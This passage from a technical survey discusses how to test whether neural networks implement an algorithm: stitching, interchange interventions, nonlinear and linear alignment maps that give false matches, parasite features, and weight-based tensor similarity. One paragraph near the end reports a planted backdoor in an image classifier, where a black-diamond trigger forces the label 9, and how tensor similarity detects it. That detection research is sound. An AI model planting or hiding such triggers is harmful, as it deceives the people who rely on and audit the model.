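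The methods become equivalent when the swap covers every dimension, because the two learned matrices then combine into a single orthogonal map from one network to the other, which is a stitch. Learning one matrix per network also reduces the work of comparing many networks, since $n$ networks require only $n$ matrices, whereas ordinary stitching in both directions requires $n(n-1)$ maps.

However, Grant acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to remove all irrelevant activity from the swapped directions. Using few directions reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The method also depends on full access to both networks. When one network could only be recorded, as is usually the case with a brain, training on the accessible network's behaviour alone gave poor swaps into the other. Adding a loss that pulled the new states towards suitable recorded ones improved these swaps.

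### Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

A stitch powerful enough to solve the task can make almost any sender look compatible. Interchange interventions have the same problem if the alignment map can be any invertible function, instead of a rotation $Q$ as in distributed alignment search.

Take the counting network with the unread copies of $u$ and $x_3$. Its middle layer holds $(c_0, c_1, c_2, c_3, u, x_3)$, and its late layers answer "odd" if $c_1 + c_3$ is above one half. On bits, the polynomial

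$$g(u, x_3) = u + x_3 - 2ux_3$$

equals $u \oplus x_3$. Let the alignment map replace $c_1$ with $c_1 - g(u, x_3)$ and leave the other five numbers alone. This map is invertible, because adding $g(u, x_3)$ undoes it. If we apply the map, swap $u$ and map back, then

$$c_1 + c_3 = g(u_{\text{source}},\, x_{3,\text{base}}).$$

The network now gives the predicted answer on all 64 pairs. By this measure, it keeps a running exclusive-or, although its late layers never read $u$ or $x_3$. The alignment map itself computed the exclusive-or and wrote the result where the network would read it.

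Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible very generally. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task abstracts any network under five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as with finite strings of text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
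- The network has enough suitably ordered layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The abstraction here is the practical version, limited to values that actual inputs produce. The second condition matters most for the parity networks. The original counting network does not meet it because its middle layer merges inputs with the same count, so no map could match more than 40 pairs there. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely meet this condition at initialisation, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, so it offers little protection in practice.

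The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. In their first task, a three-layer network received four short vectors and judged whether the first two and the last two were either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. It was over 99% accurate. With rotations as alignment maps, algorithms that compute the equality of one or both pairs fitted the early layers better than the third. The original distributed alignment search experiments had found the same pattern, which would suggest that the equalities become hard to manipulate in the third layer. With nonlinear maps built from invertible neural networks, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80% even in randomly initialised networks.

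The language-model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, the order of the two names. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These results go beyond the theorem, because the untrained models could not do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map fitted nearly perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance.

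The learned map had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that had not appeared in training, presumably because it had memorised something about the particular names. A researcher who left whole names out of the map's training would therefore have caught the false match in that experiment. But some of the other false matches generalised to new inputs of the same kind, so testing on unseen data does not catch them all.

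### Whether linear maps are the answer

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues accept this if there is good reason to think the network represents the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to choose between a simple map that fits poorly and a complex one that fits well. This is the dilemma in their title, and a similar one arose in an earlier debate about how powerful a probe should be.

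*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), treats the choice of map as partly a philosophical question, because whether to require linearity depends on which operations on the network we accept as evidence that it implements an algorithm. On this view, the theorem shows that the notion of implementation is empty if we accept every operation, which is a reason to restrict the operations rather than abandon the notion.

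How restrictive linearity is depends on how often networks use nonlinear representations. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations, but write that nobody knew of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for nonlinear representations is strong. If they are right, a linear test will sometimes reject an algorithm that the network runs.

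Linear maps can also accept an algorithm that the network does not run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Imagine a layer with two units. The first is −1 on the base and 1 on the source, but the later layers do not read it. The second controls the output but is 0 on every normal input. Rotate by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate that lies halfway between them. The base state changes as follows:

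$$(-1,\, 0) \;\mapsto\; (0,\, 1).$$

The second unit is now active and the output changes. The swap itself has connected the first unit to a normally dormant pathway, which makes it look as though the network ordinarily uses the information in that unit.

Makelov and colleagues regard such a result as an illusion because it relies on a direction in the network's null space, which has no effect on the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that relying on the null space is not a fault in itself. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the reply meant that a faithful representation in one layer need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. Swapping the true variable may then also change activations along some of those directions. The reply is sound, but it does not make the two-unit case a correct explanation. It means that we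 cannot distinguish misleading swaps from good ones just by checking for a null-space component.

### Directions that the network does not connect

Sutter and colleagues found a more general version of the problem, in which neither direction has to be dormant. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and another steers the output. An alignment map reads the feature from the first and writes the change along the second. They call the result a parasite feature if the network does not connect the two directions. They prove that a linear map can do this if the states form groups along the first direction that are tight and well separated compared with how far the output has to move along the second. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

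For a deliberately absurd test, they hypothesised that the language model Pythia-1B makes the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. English does not work this way, and the model had no reason to learn it. A rotation alone had some effect on the verb, and adding an invertible linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates made the effect strong. The swaps then changed the verb's number according to the subject's gender, as they would if the model used the false algorithm.

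A second test examined a more plausible algorithm, in which Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 does not. If we replace the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second, the algorithm predicts 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map could.

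High accuracy would normally count as evidence for the algorithm. To check, Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map found. The model's accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. They also moved states within the subspace and observed the outputs. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions aligned.

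These checks make it unlikely that the carry variable in this subspace is the one the model uses. They are not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a removed component. Sutter and colleagues also note that the model may represent the carry in a nonlinear way that their map did not find. Removing the directions tests whether the network needs them during normal operation, which swaps alone do not show.

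### Several algorithms for one network

Even when the map is not misleading, more than one algorithm can fit the same network, as Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. *Parasite Features* summarises their result as non-identifiability, meaning that the test does not single out one explanation.

It is sometimes harmless for one network to fit two algorithms. In the task with four vectors, one algorithm checks whether the vectors in each pair are equal and then combines the two results. Another checks the first pair and then does the rest in a single step. A network that runs the first algorithm also fits the second, because the second describes the same process in less detail.

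The harmful cases are those in which the algorithms conflict at the same level. With the nonlinear map, the counting network with unread units fits the running exclusive-or just as well as it fits its own procedure. A researcher who compared it with the running network and asked only whether one algorithm fitted both would find that the running exclusive-or does. Before concluding that two networks share an algorithm, researchers should also test the main alternatives with equally flexible maps, because a high score for one algorithm is weak evidence if the others score just as high.

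### Comparing weights instead of fitting a map

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid both the fitted map and the choice of test inputs by comparing the networks' weights. Their method, tensor similarity, works only for networks whose layers multiply and add. A typical layer has the form

$$D\big((L\tilde{x}) \odot (R\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input with a constant 1 added, $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A stack of such layers computes a polynomial. Its coefficients form a large array of numbers, or tensor.

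Different weights can give the same polynomial. Exchanging $L$ and $R$, for instance, changes nothing, because the order of multiplication does not matter. Tensor similarity averages over such reorderings and then computes a form of cosine similarity. For two networks with output functions $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$, the guarantee is

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B}) = 1 \iff \mathcal{A} = \lambda\mathcal{B} \text{ for some } \lambda > 0.$$

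A perfect score therefore means that the networks give the same output for every possible input, up to a positive factor.

Tensor similarity is useful for finding behaviour that ordinary test data miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers, then added a backdoor that made it classify any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal test images remained 81%. They measured how sharply tensor similarity and output comparisons separated versions of the network from before and after the change. On normal images, comparing outputs gave a separation of only 0.09. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing about the diamond in advance.

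The measure guarantees only that two networks have the same input-output function, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present it as a way to verify that the networks' internal logic is identical. If we write the bits of the parity problem as 1 and −1, the parity is their product. One network can compute $x_1x_2$ and then multiply by $x_3$, while another computes $x_2x_3$ and then multiplies by $x_1$. They have the same polynomial and a similarity of 1, but an interchange intervention on the intermediate product would distinguish them.

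Using the measure to compare the polynomials of the early layers alone would again require a map from one network's hidden units to the other's, and the result would depend on which maps the researcher allowed. The map is needed because the measure compares outputs coordinate by coordinate, and the hidden units of separately trained networks do not correspond.
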